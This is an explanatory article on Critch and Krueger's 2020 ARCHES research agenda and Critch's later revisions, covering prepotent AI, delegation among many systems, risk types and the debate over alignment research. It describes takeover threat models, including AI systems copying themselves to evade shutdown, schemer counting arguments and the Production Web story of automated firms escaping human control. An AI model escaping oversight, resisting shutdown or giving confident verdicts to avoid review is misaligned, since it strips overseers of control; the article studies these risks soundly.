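# ARCHES: Critch and Krueger's 2020 Research Agenda for Human Existential Safety, and How Critch Revised It

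## What ARCHES argued: prepotent AI and delegation to many systems

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES) is a 2020 research agenda in which Andrew Critch and David Krueger asked how technical work on artificial intelligence might raise or lower humanity's chance of survival. Critch was then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger was at Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal. The agenda is more than a hundred pages long and covers twenty-nine research directions, from tools for inspecting neural networks to the game theory of machines that can read each other's code. It also discusses how the work could backfire.

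Most earlier technical research on catastrophic risk from AI dealt with alignment, which means getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what a particular person or institution wants. Critch and Krueger regarded alignment as a prerequisite for survival and built their agenda on two broader ideas. Prepotent AI is AI with vast effects on the Earth that humans cannot stop. In delegation, humans hand tasks to AI systems, often with many people and systems involved at once.

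Critch and Krueger wrote for AI researchers at any level who already had some interest in the subject. They did not set out to show that extinction is likely, or that preventing it should override other ethical aims. Their argument for paying attention to the risk starts by contrasting natural and man-made dangers. Under Laplace's rule of succession, an event that has not happened in n trials has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Humanity has survived the last 100 centuries, so the rule gives a chance of 1/102, or about 1%, of natural extinction in the coming century. Critch and Krueger call this use of the rule naive and treat the figure as an upper bound. Humanity has no comparable record of surviving new technologies. *Extinction of the human species*, a later review of the academic literature, adds that some cataclysms in the distant past might have wiped out humans had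 they happened today. It concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but cannot be ruled out.

### Existential safety

Critch and Krueger use "existential safety" to mean preventing AI from causing literal human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the phrase "existential risk", also counts futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of their potential. Critch and Krueger left those out because researchers can agree more easily on what extinction is, and on wanting to avoid it, than on which other futures are as bad. Their agenda therefore doesn't cover a permanent worldwide tyranny.

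In a September 2020 podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, Critch explained why the field needed "existential safety" as a separate term. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, an essay from the following month, repeats much of what he said. People worried about extinction had been using "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it, so much so that Critch had often heard that keeping self-driving cars from crashing was not really AI safety. He said that safety ordinarily means preventing acute harms, which happen in one place at one time. Ethics supplies principles that let many agents work together without ruining things for one another. Existential safety draws on both, because a species can die out over years through the combined effects of many industries.

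Critch and Krueger judged that the AI of 2020 was too limited to threaten humanity's existence, but they saw two ways its problems could matter later. A safety technique that works on current systems may also work on stronger ones, or it may fail on them and leave people falsely confident. Questions of fairness, accountability and transparency could also become questions of survival once AI systems have enough influence over the world.

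### Prepotent AI

An AI system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would meet two conditions:

- It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of humans living at the time could stop or reverse that transformation, even if every one of them suddenly agreed that they should. Steering the change somewhere else does not count as stopping it.

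The unanimity test makes the definition stricter than it may look. If countries keep burning coal because none will quit first, the coal economy is still not unstoppable in this sense, because humanity could quit if everyone agreed. The same is true of an AI system that runs food distribution and that no government dares to switch off. Critch and Krueger worry about such systems and warn that "just turn it off" may be politically impossible, but political paralysis alone does not make a system prepotent.

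The condition about impact corresponds roughly to "transformative AI", a term from the funder Open Philanthropy, so prepotent AI is transformative AI that humans cannot stop. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger avoided starting from superintelligence, partly because Bostrom's argument that it would be unstoppable seems to assume something like a rational agent pursuing goals. They wanted a concept that also fit a swarm of simple machines, or an economy. In its announcement, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020), CHAI went further and said prepotence was likely to arrive before superintelligence.

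Critch and Krueger name three capabilities that might each be enough:

- **Technological autonomy.** A system that outdoes the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals could build prepotent systems. It could also expand its own activity past the point where humans can contend with it, much as human industry expanded past the other animals.
- **Replication speed.** Machines might copy themselves and consume resources faster than civilisation can respond. A virus kills a large organism this way without being more intelligent than its host in any natural sense. It only has to get past the immune system, which is one narrow problem.
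- **Social acumen.** A system might persuade nations to hand over control of their resources, suddenly or by degrees. As a precedent for the power of words, Critch and Krueger point to the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to one man's highly influential speech and writing at a time of unrest.

These examples support the claim that prepotence demands less than superintelligence, but not equally well. A system that beats all the world's top researchers together is already close to what Bostrom meant by superintelligence. The virus is a better example, because it could have the power to overwhelm humanity without any general intelligence.

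No existing system appears to be prepotent. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so some of the conditions for losing control have begun to appear.

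Prepotent AI is not necessarily deadly. Critch and Krueger reserve the term misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI) for systems whose deployment brings about conditions in which humans cannot survive. A system may be released as an ordinary product, become prepotent later, and become unsurvivable after that.

ARCHES defines a category between prepotent AI and MPAI called "extinctive" AI, which leads to human extinction even though humanity could have prevented it at every point. The paper concedes that this category may be very important but sets it aside, partly because Critch and Krueger expect prepotent systems to be unsurvivable by default. That was a serious omission, because one would expect rival companies and governments to fail to act on a danger they could still stop, and those rivalries take up much of the rest of the agenda.

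### The Human Fragility Argument

Why would prepotent AI be unsurvivable by default? The reasoning runs as follows.

1. Humans need a narrow set of physical conditions: oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, tolerable temperature, pressure and radiation, and air and water free of many poisons. Machines already work on the sea floor, in space and on Mars.
2. Prepotent AI, by definition, changes the Earth on a global scale in a way humans cannot halt.
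3. Many kinds of change would, if they went on long enough, break at least one of those conditions. Each single route to disaster is unlikely, but there are many routes.
4. So a prepotent system that nobody has made any effort to make safe will probably leave the Earth unsurvivable.
5. More and better-coordinated effort lowers the risk, but without a rigorous theory of global human safety nobody can say by how much.

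An example with invented numbers illustrates the third step. If survival depends on twenty conditions, and a given transformation has an independent 5% chance of breaking each one, the chance that all twenty hold is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%. The probability of extinction is then about 64%, although no single route to it has a probability above 5%. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which would fail if, for example, a system were built to keep the biosphere within its present limits, because that would protect all twenty conditions at once.

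Some critics accept that humans can survive only in a narrow range of conditions but doubt that killing everyone is easy. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, made that case in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, drawing on a RAND study that was sceptical about extinction by AI. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replied that an AI which had taken lasting control would not need to hurry, because it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. Critch and Krueger reason similarly that changes compound because nobody can stop them. If loss of control is permanent, the difficulty of killing everyone quickly matters much less. But permanent loss of control would not necessarily lead to extinction, since an unstoppable change could level off at a point where people can still live.

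The most doubtful step is the comparison Critch and Krueger use to support the fourth premise. They write that an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI system would most likely be unsurvivable, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be. Planets form without regard to human needs, whereas developers choose an AI system's training data, reward some of its behaviour and discard versions that customers would refuse to use.

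In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists, 2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope raised this kind of objection to a related argument, that AI systems will probably scheme against their makers because there are more possible schemers than possible non-schemers. They replied that the number of possibilities of each kind is no evidence of which ones training will produce.

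*Counting arguments in AI safety* shows that the difficulty also arises outside AI, using a classic puzzle about drawing a chord across a circle at random. The probability that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if the two endpoints are random, 1/2 if the midpoint is a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if the midpoint is a random point in the disc. "At random" therefore has no meaning until someone specifies the process. The phrase "Most potential future states of the Earth", which opens Critch and Krueger's formal statement of their argument, has the same defect.

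There is also evidence that developers can shift the odds. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that what a model's training text says about AI affects how aligned the model turns out to be. One of its test questions concerns an AI system that must judge the safety of a situation unlike anything in its training data. The aligned choice is to say that the situation is unfamiliar and ask for human review, while the misaligned choice is to give a confident verdict to avoid delaying deployment. Answers to such questions do show that developers' efforts can change the distribution, but they are very different from the behavior of a system that could transform the Earth.

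Critch and Krueger describe the danger in terms of the distribution from which prepotent AI would come, which they say depends on how much coordinated effort humanity puts into safety. In effect, they argue that the risk is high with no effort and falls as effort increases, but they don't say how steeply. They mention the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which implies that tightly coupled complex systems will fail by default, and, as a counterpoint, the record of organisations that have run hazardous systems for decades without incident. They don't choose between the two.

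Nobody has since supplied the missing curve. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds that catastrophe remains possible in toy models even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees of alignment. Estimating its probability would require a prior distribution over the imperfect values that the AI system might have learned, which the paper does not provide. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines why sceptics resist the step from misaligned goals to catastrophe. On many definitions, a misaligned goal is one that humans find undesirable, and an agent can have such goals without caring about them enough to disempower anybody. Critch and Krueger avoid this objection by including extinction in their definition of misalignment, but this leaves open how many prepotent systems would fit the definition.

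The Human Fragility Argument is a sound warning against assuming safety, but it does not fully justify expecting extinction from systems that people have worked to make safe. The reply based on training is strongest for a single system with a single developer. Nobody trains the combined behaviour of thousands of systems with different owners, which is the situation that most of the rest of the agenda addresses.

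### From one system to many

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI as delegation, and label each case by the number of human stakeholders, then the number of AI systems. One person relying on one system is single/single delegation, and one person relying on several is single/multi. A committee that shares one system is multi/single, and a society of people and machines is multi/multi. A stakeholder counts as "single" if it is one person or an institution united enough for the system to treat it as one.

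Critch and Krueger preferred these terms to "alignment" because it becomes unclear what alignment means when there are many people and many AI systems. In the podcast, Critch imagined such a situation, with some people growing rich very fast and others growing poor. The systems are perhaps aligned with some of the people, but it is debatable whether that makes them aligned. One can still ask whether the technology led to extinction without settling that debate.

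Humans need three abilities to delegate successfully to an AI system. Comprehension is understanding how the system works and what it will do. Instruction is conveying to the system what it should do. Control is keeping or regaining command of the situation when comprehension and instruction have failed, for example by shutting the system down. Critch and Krueger illustrate these abilities with a chief executive, Alice, and her employee Bob. Alice needs some idea of what Bob can do, a way to explain her wishes to him, and the power to revoke his building pass if he starts behaving erratically. Focusing on human abilities keeps responsibility with the humans and avoids assuming that the machine has wants of its own.

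The multiplicity thesis holds that single/single delegation will not last. Soon after someone learns to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, incentives will draw in more people, more systems or both. Critch and Krueger trace four pathways:

- Outsiders seek a share in owning or controlling the system because it is so consequential.
- Its creators, perhaps surprised by their own success, fall out over how to use it.
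- The creators copy the system and sell the copies.
- Other research groups see what it can do and reproduce its capabilities.

The thesis is uncomfortable for alignment research because success would leave little time to work out how all the resulting AI systems will interact. A company cannot sell a powerful system that will not do what its customer wants, so Critch expected good single/single solutions to be what moves AI from the laboratory into the economy.

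Whether that matters depends on how well people would cope with it. On an optimistic view, institutions would coordinate without any new technical tools. Governments agreed to ban ozone-destroying chemicals in the Montreal Protocol in 1987, only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. The engineers of the Internet Engineering Task Force created and governed the internet's basic protocols with no formal hierarchy. On a pessimistic view, technology changes faster than the people in charge of it can adapt. In the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, competing firms' trading algorithms interacted in ways nobody had planned. In the First World War, generals used outdated tactics, sending soldiers against machine guns and mustard gas.

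These cases differ more in speed than in goodwill. Fourteen years is a quick response in diplomacy but far too slow for a crash that unfolds in an afternoon. Critch and Krueger illustrate this with a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of humanity can suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might speed up, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power.

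Critch and Krueger do not predict which view will prove right, but they make the value judgement that it is wise to work on multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. They add that pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent the outcomes they expect. The claim is modest enough that someone fairly hopeful about institutions can accept it, and it does not show that a researcher should choose this work over single/single alignment.

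### Nine types of risk

Critch and Krueger sort the ways humanity might deploy MPAI into two tiers. Tier 1 lists types of deployment events. This list is exhaustive because each type corresponds to the answer to one question in a decision tree about the developers. Tier 2 lists social conditions that make those events more likely, but Critch and Krueger do not claim that this list is complete.

| Type | What goes wrong |
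|---|---|
| 1a. Uncoordinated development | No single team is mainly responsible for the MPAI. |
| 1b. Unrecognized prepotence | A team does not realise that its system is, or will become, prepotent. |
| 1c. Unrecognized misalignment | A team recognises the system's power but not that humans cannot survive it. |
| 1d. Involuntary deployment | An accident, a theft, the system's own actions or later events defeat the developers' intentions. |
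| 1e. Voluntary deployment | Developers deploy MPAI willingly, out of indifference, malice or confusion. |
| 2a. Unsafe development races | Competing teams take irresponsible risks in order to win. |
| 2b. Economic displacement | AI systems crowd humans out of the economy, and humans lose their bargaining power. |
| 2c. Human enfeeblement | People grow weaker in body or mind as machines do more for them. |
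| 2d. Discourse impairment | Alarmism, party politics, secrecy or the taint of science fiction spoils discussion of the risk. |

Type 1a, uncoordinated development, least resembles the familiar picture of a laboratory losing control of its creation. Suppose that Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages an online platform for machine-learning development. The system is not prepotent because it lacks one cognitive ability. Group B then publishes an open-source algorithm, which Group A's system discovers and uses to acquire the missing ability. Neither group built a prepotent system, and no one has tried to make the result safe. Some members of both groups may have seen the danger but had local incentives to carry on.

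Critch and Krueger call the build-up of such ingredients "AI pollution". They propose that trusted assessors track what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do in combination. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* asked whether anyone could make such a forecast without already knowing how to build the dangerous system. This worry is serious because a thousand public components form 499,500 pairs, not counting larger combinations, and an accurate list of the dangerous combinations would also serve as instructions.

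In Type 2b, economic displacement, idealistic people set up autonomous corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. These firms outcompete companies run by humans. Other autonomous firms move into mining, oil drilling and forestry and sell raw materials to the rest. Eventually the autonomous firms can sustain and expand an economy among themselves, and humans have nothing left to offer that would influence them. Critch and Krueger suggest that such an economy could be prepotent as a whole. It would then also be Type 1a, since no one person or institution would have decided to create it. By the Human Fragility Argument, its resource consumption or waste would endanger people by default, unless its leading firms coordinated to give humans something like welfare and environmental protection for reasons unrelated to what humans produce.

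The scenario requires neither malice nor superintelligence, and it shows most clearly why Critch and Krueger thought alignment with individual users would not be enough. The argument is weakest where it moves from lost bargaining power to prepotence. People who can no longer sell anything to a corporation may still own it, tax it, regulate it or send soldiers to close it, and by the unanimity test the machine economy is not prepotent while people keep those powers. Critch and Krueger do not explain how people would lose them. Critch's later story of the Production Web, in which automated companies trade with one another until humans lose control and die out, starts from the same economy.

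## From twenty-nine unranked directions to ten scored research areas

Critch and Krueger connect each of their twenty-nine research directions to one or more of the risks on their list. They group the directions by type of delegation, and within each type by the human ability the work would strengthen.

| Delegation | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
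| Single/multi | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Multi/multi | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

ARCHES lists only four directions under multi/multi delegation, although Critch and Krueger wanted researchers to prepare for it early. The count understates their interest, because they list a direction that applies to several types of delegation under the simplest type. For example, tools for inspecting neural networks appear under single/single comprehension, but regulators and rival companies could use them too.

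Critch and Krueger list no research directions for single/multi control. They describe some of the problems and leave the research ideas to others. A shutdown procedure may be safe for one system but not for many at once, just as a hospital can cope when one doctor stays home sick but not when all of them do. It is also unclear what shutting down a system means if it can first send a copy of its code to another machine.

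Critch and Krueger expect research on single/single delegation to help with the more complex types, and research on comprehension to help with instruction and then control. A breakthrough in single/single delegation would therefore help later research, but the multiplicity thesis implies that it would also soon lead to the deployment of many systems, perhaps before that research is ready. People usually learn from premature releases, but they could not do so if a release killed everyone.

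### Direction 29: human-compatible equilibria

For most directions, Critch and Krueger give an analogy from human affairs, a scenario in which the work might prevent extinction, some existing research to build on, and the harm that the work could do. The last direction, on human-compatible equilibria, follows this pattern. It covers the question of which economic and social roles would carry little or no incentive to replace a human with an AI system.

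In the analogy, Alice runs a small business and writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire firms that specialise in search rankings, so she pays one to design her layout. When she falls behind again, she lets the firm choose her headlines, and eventually it writes whole posts. At each step she did better by handing over more of the blog, though no one set out to remove her from it.

AI systems might replace people in this way because they are faster or make better decisions. They might also be easier to trust, since a computer, unlike a human, can produce a record of its internal processes. Critch and Krueger connect all three possibilities to economic displacement and human enfeeblement.

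Critch and Krueger borrow the concept of program equilibrium from the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz to study the problem mathematically. Two players each submit a computer program, and the programs can read each other's code before they play. The pair is in equilibrium if neither player, having seen the other's program, would want to replace their own. Critch and Krueger extend this to a human H, a program P that models the human, and an AI system Q. The three form a human-compatible equilibrium if P and Q are in program equilibrium and how P plays against Q is an excellent predictor of how H plays against Q.

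If two programs each try to predict the other by running it, neither finishes. Critch showed in 2019 that programs can avoid this loop by searching for proofs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would make that statement true, because both programs would find the proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a statement with this property has a proof, so the programs do cooperate. Critch's version of the theorem covers programs that can search for only a limited time.

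Critch and Krueger propose building something similar with models of human decision-making from cognitive science. An AI system could then cooperate with a person by relying on the model, and people would not be shut out of a machine economy just because they cannot prove they are trustworthy. But someone would still have to show that the model predicts the person well, even when the person has a lot to gain by behaving differently. Critch and Krueger also say in their discussion of side effects that the same mathematics could help AI systems cooperate with one another and exclude humans.

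In the preface to ARCHES, Critch and Krueger decline to argue for any order of priority among the twenty-nine research directions. They chose the directions partly for variety, and kept those with possible harms because excluding them would have left almost nothing. Some of the motivations for the directions conflict. This caution made sense for a first survey, but it gave little help to a student choosing what to work on.

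### Critch's scores

Critch offered that help five months later in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. He assessed ten existing fields rather than the directions in ARCHES, many of which were proposals for where a field might go. He also widened the meaning of "existential safety" to cover outcomes as morally serious as extinction.

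Critch scored each field out of ten on three measures. Helpfulness is the likely effect of new contributions on existential safety, given that other people may use them for other purposes. Educational value is how much a researcher who cares about existential safety would learn from the field. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what he thought necessary, regardless of how fashionable the field is.

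| Research area | What it studies | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Making AI systems' reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for the effects of AI | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | Turning many people's preferences into a group decision | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
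| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | Making automated decisions fair | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimization | Stopping AI systems from causing incidental harm | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | The basic theory of decision-making agents | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI systems that interact | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
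| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keeping AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | Teaching AI systems what people want | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective" and says he gave essentially no weight to other researchers' judgement. He gives no formula for them, so they are best read as a summary of his opinions.

Critch gave low scores for different reasons. Preference learning scores 1 because he thought new work there would do little good. Agent foundations scores 3 because he thought it could do a lot of good or a lot of harm. In his example of its value, people hand tasks to AI systems a million times, and any one of those decisions could end in catastrophe. To be even 55% sure that all of them are safe, one needs to be about 99.99994% sure of each. That requires a very good understanding of how agents make decisions,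 but advertisers or the builders of a dangerous AI system could use the same understanding. Raemon, who reviewed the post for LessWrong's retrospective on 2020, was surprised that the 3 reflected both large potential benefits and large potential harms, and complained that the table doesn't show this.

### Does alignment research mainly speed up deployment?

Preference learning and robustness were central to alignment research, so their scores were provocative on a forum devoted to the field, and Critch apologised in advance to anyone he might offend. He argued that companies already have strong commercial reasons to work on both areas, so further progress would mostly let them release powerful systems sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties.

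Critch considered two ways alignment might still help with existential safety. Alignment could serve as a metaphor for keeping the global effects of AI compatible with human existence, but the metaphor leaves out the interactions among many people and systems that worried him most. Someone could also use aligned AI to police other dangerous technology. He thought this came close to taking over the world in the name of safety, which is not something to encourage many people to attempt.

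Paul Christiano, a co-author of an influential 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, replied that Critch had overlooked the most direct benefit. If developers can control what their AI systems try to do, very capable systems are less likely to try to do things that nobody wants.

Christiano also questioned Critch's view of how companies decide when to release a product. Critch seemed to assume they wait for a fixed level of reliability, so better research changes only the release date. Christiano thought companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company releases a system once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10, and without further research it would have released one that scored 5 on each. If researchers raise reliability to 7, the company can release the system with a speed of 3. The release may still come earlier, but the product is more reliable.

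Critch acknowledged that he treated reliability as almost the only factor, because he thought it dominated real decisions about deployment. That may be true of aircraft, which regulators do not allow to fly unless they meet a set standard, but it is less convincing for software, which companies often release with known faults and fix later. Critch gave no evidence about how AI companies make these decisions, though his scores of 1 depend heavily on how they do.

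Two other commenters used Critch's own reasoning against him. One, writing as Nisan, pointed out that better alignment techniques might make it easier to demand that companies not sell products that do things no one wants. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, observed that most public demands on AI will be vague, such as a demand that systems be fair. To meet that demand, developers have to work out which behaviour counts as fair, train a system to behave that way, and make sure it still does so in new situations. The last two steps need something very close to preference learning and robustness research. Critch answered neither commenter in the thread. Shah's point is hard to reconcile with the bottom two scores, because Critch thought technical research helps most when it shows how to meet such demands.

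### Governance demand

Critch uses "governance demand" to mean social or political pressure for AI to have, or avoid, certain effects on society. One of his examples is Twitter's policy of protecting civic integrity, which he saw as a response to pressure from its employees and the public. Customer demand is different because a customer may be happy with a product that harms other people.

Critch wanted researchers to anticipate these demands, legitimise them and fulfil them. Lawmakers rarely require something that looks technically impossible. Companies can call a demand unreasonable, and may believe it, if a solution is ten years of research away, but that excuse is much weaker if a working method already exists. Computer scientists can therefore make a future law more likely by starting on the problem before politicians take it up. Critch insisted that they must not exaggerate how complete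 their solutions are.

This argument explains most of the top half of the table. Interpretability could help developers avoid misjudging their own systems, and could let rival countries check each other's AI well enough to sign treaties. Fairness research makes computer scientists think about society as a whole, and Critch adds that it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say. Work on accountability might lead researchers who dislike opaque algorithms to question the lack of transparency at AI companies.

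Critch compared those companies with drug makers. Most drug companies are not allowed to create synthetic viruses without certification, and those with permission must follow standard safety procedures and submit to outside audits. In 2020, by contrast, he found virtually no public rules to stop a company from knowingly developing a misaligned superintelligence in a private laboratory.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Critch at CHAI, welcomed the argument in *Andrew Critch on AI Existential Safety* (2021). She liked its clear account of how work on accountability and governance could reduce existential risk, though she admitted some bias because she worked in that area.

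Daniel Filan, who had commented on a draft of ARCHES, objected that Critch wrote as if demands for governance were generally good, when many are unjust or ineffective. Established companies may capture their regulator and use the rules to keep out competitors. Voters and officials may regulate activities they know little about. Critch had praised the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, for giving humanity, at least in Europe, a bargaining position against technology companies. Filan replied that the European Union is not the same as the people of Europe, and that the details of its rules matter. He did agree that letting more people make demands on AI companies would probably improve existential safety, because nearly everyone wants humanity to survive.

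Critch answered that he valued the GDPR because it had started a process by which governments decide what companies' systems may know about people, and later rules could improve on it. He valued fairness research because people fight less when things are fairer. But he accepted Filan's conclusion that researchers should support only legitimate demands. Researchers then need a way to recognise legitimate demands in advance, and Critch offered only the general aim of favouring demands that would help stabilise society.

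### The "alignment revolution"

Critch gave computational social choice a score of 7 because he expected an "alignment revolution", in which companies would learn to build powerful AI systems that reliably serve individual users and then sell them widely. Sales would bring in money and information, while hoarding the systems would make a company look antisocial and alarm politicians.

Critch feared that society would then become too complicated for people to follow. Millions of capable systems would act for different owners, faster than humans could monitor. Other algorithms would have to hold them accountable, forming a kind of "algorithmic government". People could instead agree to slow down. Critch did not think existing legal norms were ready to manage an economy of such systems, but he considered them much better than the replacements that computer scientists tend to propose.

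An algorithmic government needs rules for weighing the wishes of many people, and computational social choice is the study of such rules. Critch considered the field more mature than any other part of computer science that deals with the structure of society as a whole, but still far from ready. He did not want to leave its questions to future AI systems, because people who had not studied the questions could not check the answers.

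Christiano saw less need for a new kind of government. He argued that a company or a state can use aligned AI just as a person can, and that AI systems that represent individuals can take part in markets and democracies. He agreed that institutions need to improve, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to improve them. He asked what would go wrong once existing institutions had AI of their own.

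Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everybody's individual power does not make society healthier, and may only hurry it towards a bad end. He argued that AI systems should also fit into society, meaning that outsiders can see what they do and recognise it as fair and beneficial. Otherwise people will fight over them and feel pressure to compete. This explains why he wanted transparency and fairness as well as obedience, but not how the fighting would kill everyone. For that, he referred Christiano to his March 2021 stories of multipolar failure.

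Shah thought the disagreement was mainly about which problems people will solve without special effort. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 10% if nobody worked on it specifically for the sake of the long-term future, partly because companies have strong incentives to avoid it. Critch might accept a similar figure, but Shah was much more optimistic that ordinary governance would handle the other problems. Raemon traced the difference to expectations about how AI will arrive. Critch expected many systems to spread gradually and interact, while researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Raemon understood them, expected the first very advanced system to gain an overwhelming advantage. If one system did gain that advantage, its alignment would matter far more than computational social choice.

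### How the forecasts look in 2026

Critch's forecast that commercial demand would end the neglect of preference learning by 2030 has held up well. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, the approach in Christiano's 2017 paper, to train ChatGPT, which it released in 2022, and other large developers adopted similar methods. The work has great commercial value, but its adoption does not settle whether Critch or Christiano was right about its effect on safety, because nobody knows what the companies would have released without it. They might have waited, or they might have sold systems that were harder to control.

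Interpretability has grown as well, and companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own teams working on it. Critch predicted this commercial interest, since developers need to understand their products to improve them. But his neglect score measures progress against need, so the field's size doesn't show whether neglect has fallen from 6 to 2, as he forecast.

The clearest change is in the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In July, Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which legislators modelled on the California and New York bills (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill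 that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The Illinois law also requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster calls this the first such requirement in any state and dates the first audits to 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

Critch's comparison with drug companies included outside audits, so Illinois has moved in the direction he wanted. The laws still let developers write their own safety frameworks, whereas a drug company needs certification before it may work on a synthetic virus. Critch and Krueger had also proposed, in Direction 26, that registration and audits begin once a developer has enough data or computing power to build something dangerous. They warned that developers might deliberately stay just below any published limit. New York's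 revenue threshold is easier to check than a technical one, but it could miss a small company with a very capable system.

None of this shows that technical research led to the laws. In a comment on Critch's post, Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment maker, noted that regulators already require such companies to document how they develop and test their products, and can keep a product off the market if the records are inadequate. He argued that governments could impose the same duties on AI developers without any advance in interpretability, fairness or accountability research. The state laws rely largely on measures of this kind, namely published plans, incident reports and audits.

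Pritzker attributed the lack of a federal law to politics. Dougherty quotes him as saying that many in Washington are captive to special interests, a problem that better algorithms would not solve. Technical work may matter more when the Illinois audits begin, because auditors will need reliable ways to test what a company tells them about its systems.

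## Extinction without a culprit: the multipolar failure stories and the dispute over them

In 2020, Christiano asked Critch what would go wrong once existing institutions had their own AI. Critch gave his fullest answer on 31 March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The post tells several short stories in which AI leads to human extinction, though no single person, company or machine is the cause. The stories are multipolar, meaning that several powerful actors have AI and none dominates. Critch cared less about the details of each story than about a kind of process he thought they all shared.

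### A walk to a restaurant

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, and illustrates it with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others carry on and that person catches up, so the walk is robust. Different people may lead and choose the route at different times, so the walk is also agent-agnostic. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

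Critch thought that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might not be enough to halt a dangerous process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies operate. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept and comments on the forum as tkgilbert, explained that to understand how a market fails, he would look at whether it has monopolies, unions and independent regulators before looking at what any particular firm does.

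Critch suggested that a robust process probably has a control loop, something like a thermostat, which turns on the heating when a room gets cold no matter who opened the window. In an economy, competition can act as the control loop. A firm that keeps slow human managers loses business to faster rivals, so it either automates or shrinks, and either way more of the economy ends up automated.

The strength of this loop depends on competition. One reviewer of the post objected that Critch assumes much of the economy always makes the most efficient change, when large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers can rebel. Such inefficiency and resistance would slow the process, and could stop it if voters or customers punished firms for automating as reliably as markets punish them for delaying.

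### The Production Web

The main story begins with an ordinary product and ends with extinction:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies use it to build "management assistants", and managers find that the software can do almost all of their work.
2. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts the software.
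3. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities trade more and more with one another. Robotic manufacturers join them, and the group no longer needs anything from companies outside it.
4. One company develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years most of the companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
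5. The companies sell people a wealth of cheap goods. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail.
6. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Courts are little help, because antitrust law looks for harm to consumers and the consumers are doing well.
7. People finally become certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then they cannot stop them, because the facilities are well defended and people's basic needs depend on them.
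8. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

Critch then retells the story with different actors doing different things.

| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1a | Companies automate management first and engineering later, and bypass the banks. |
| 1b | Companies automate engineering first and management later. |
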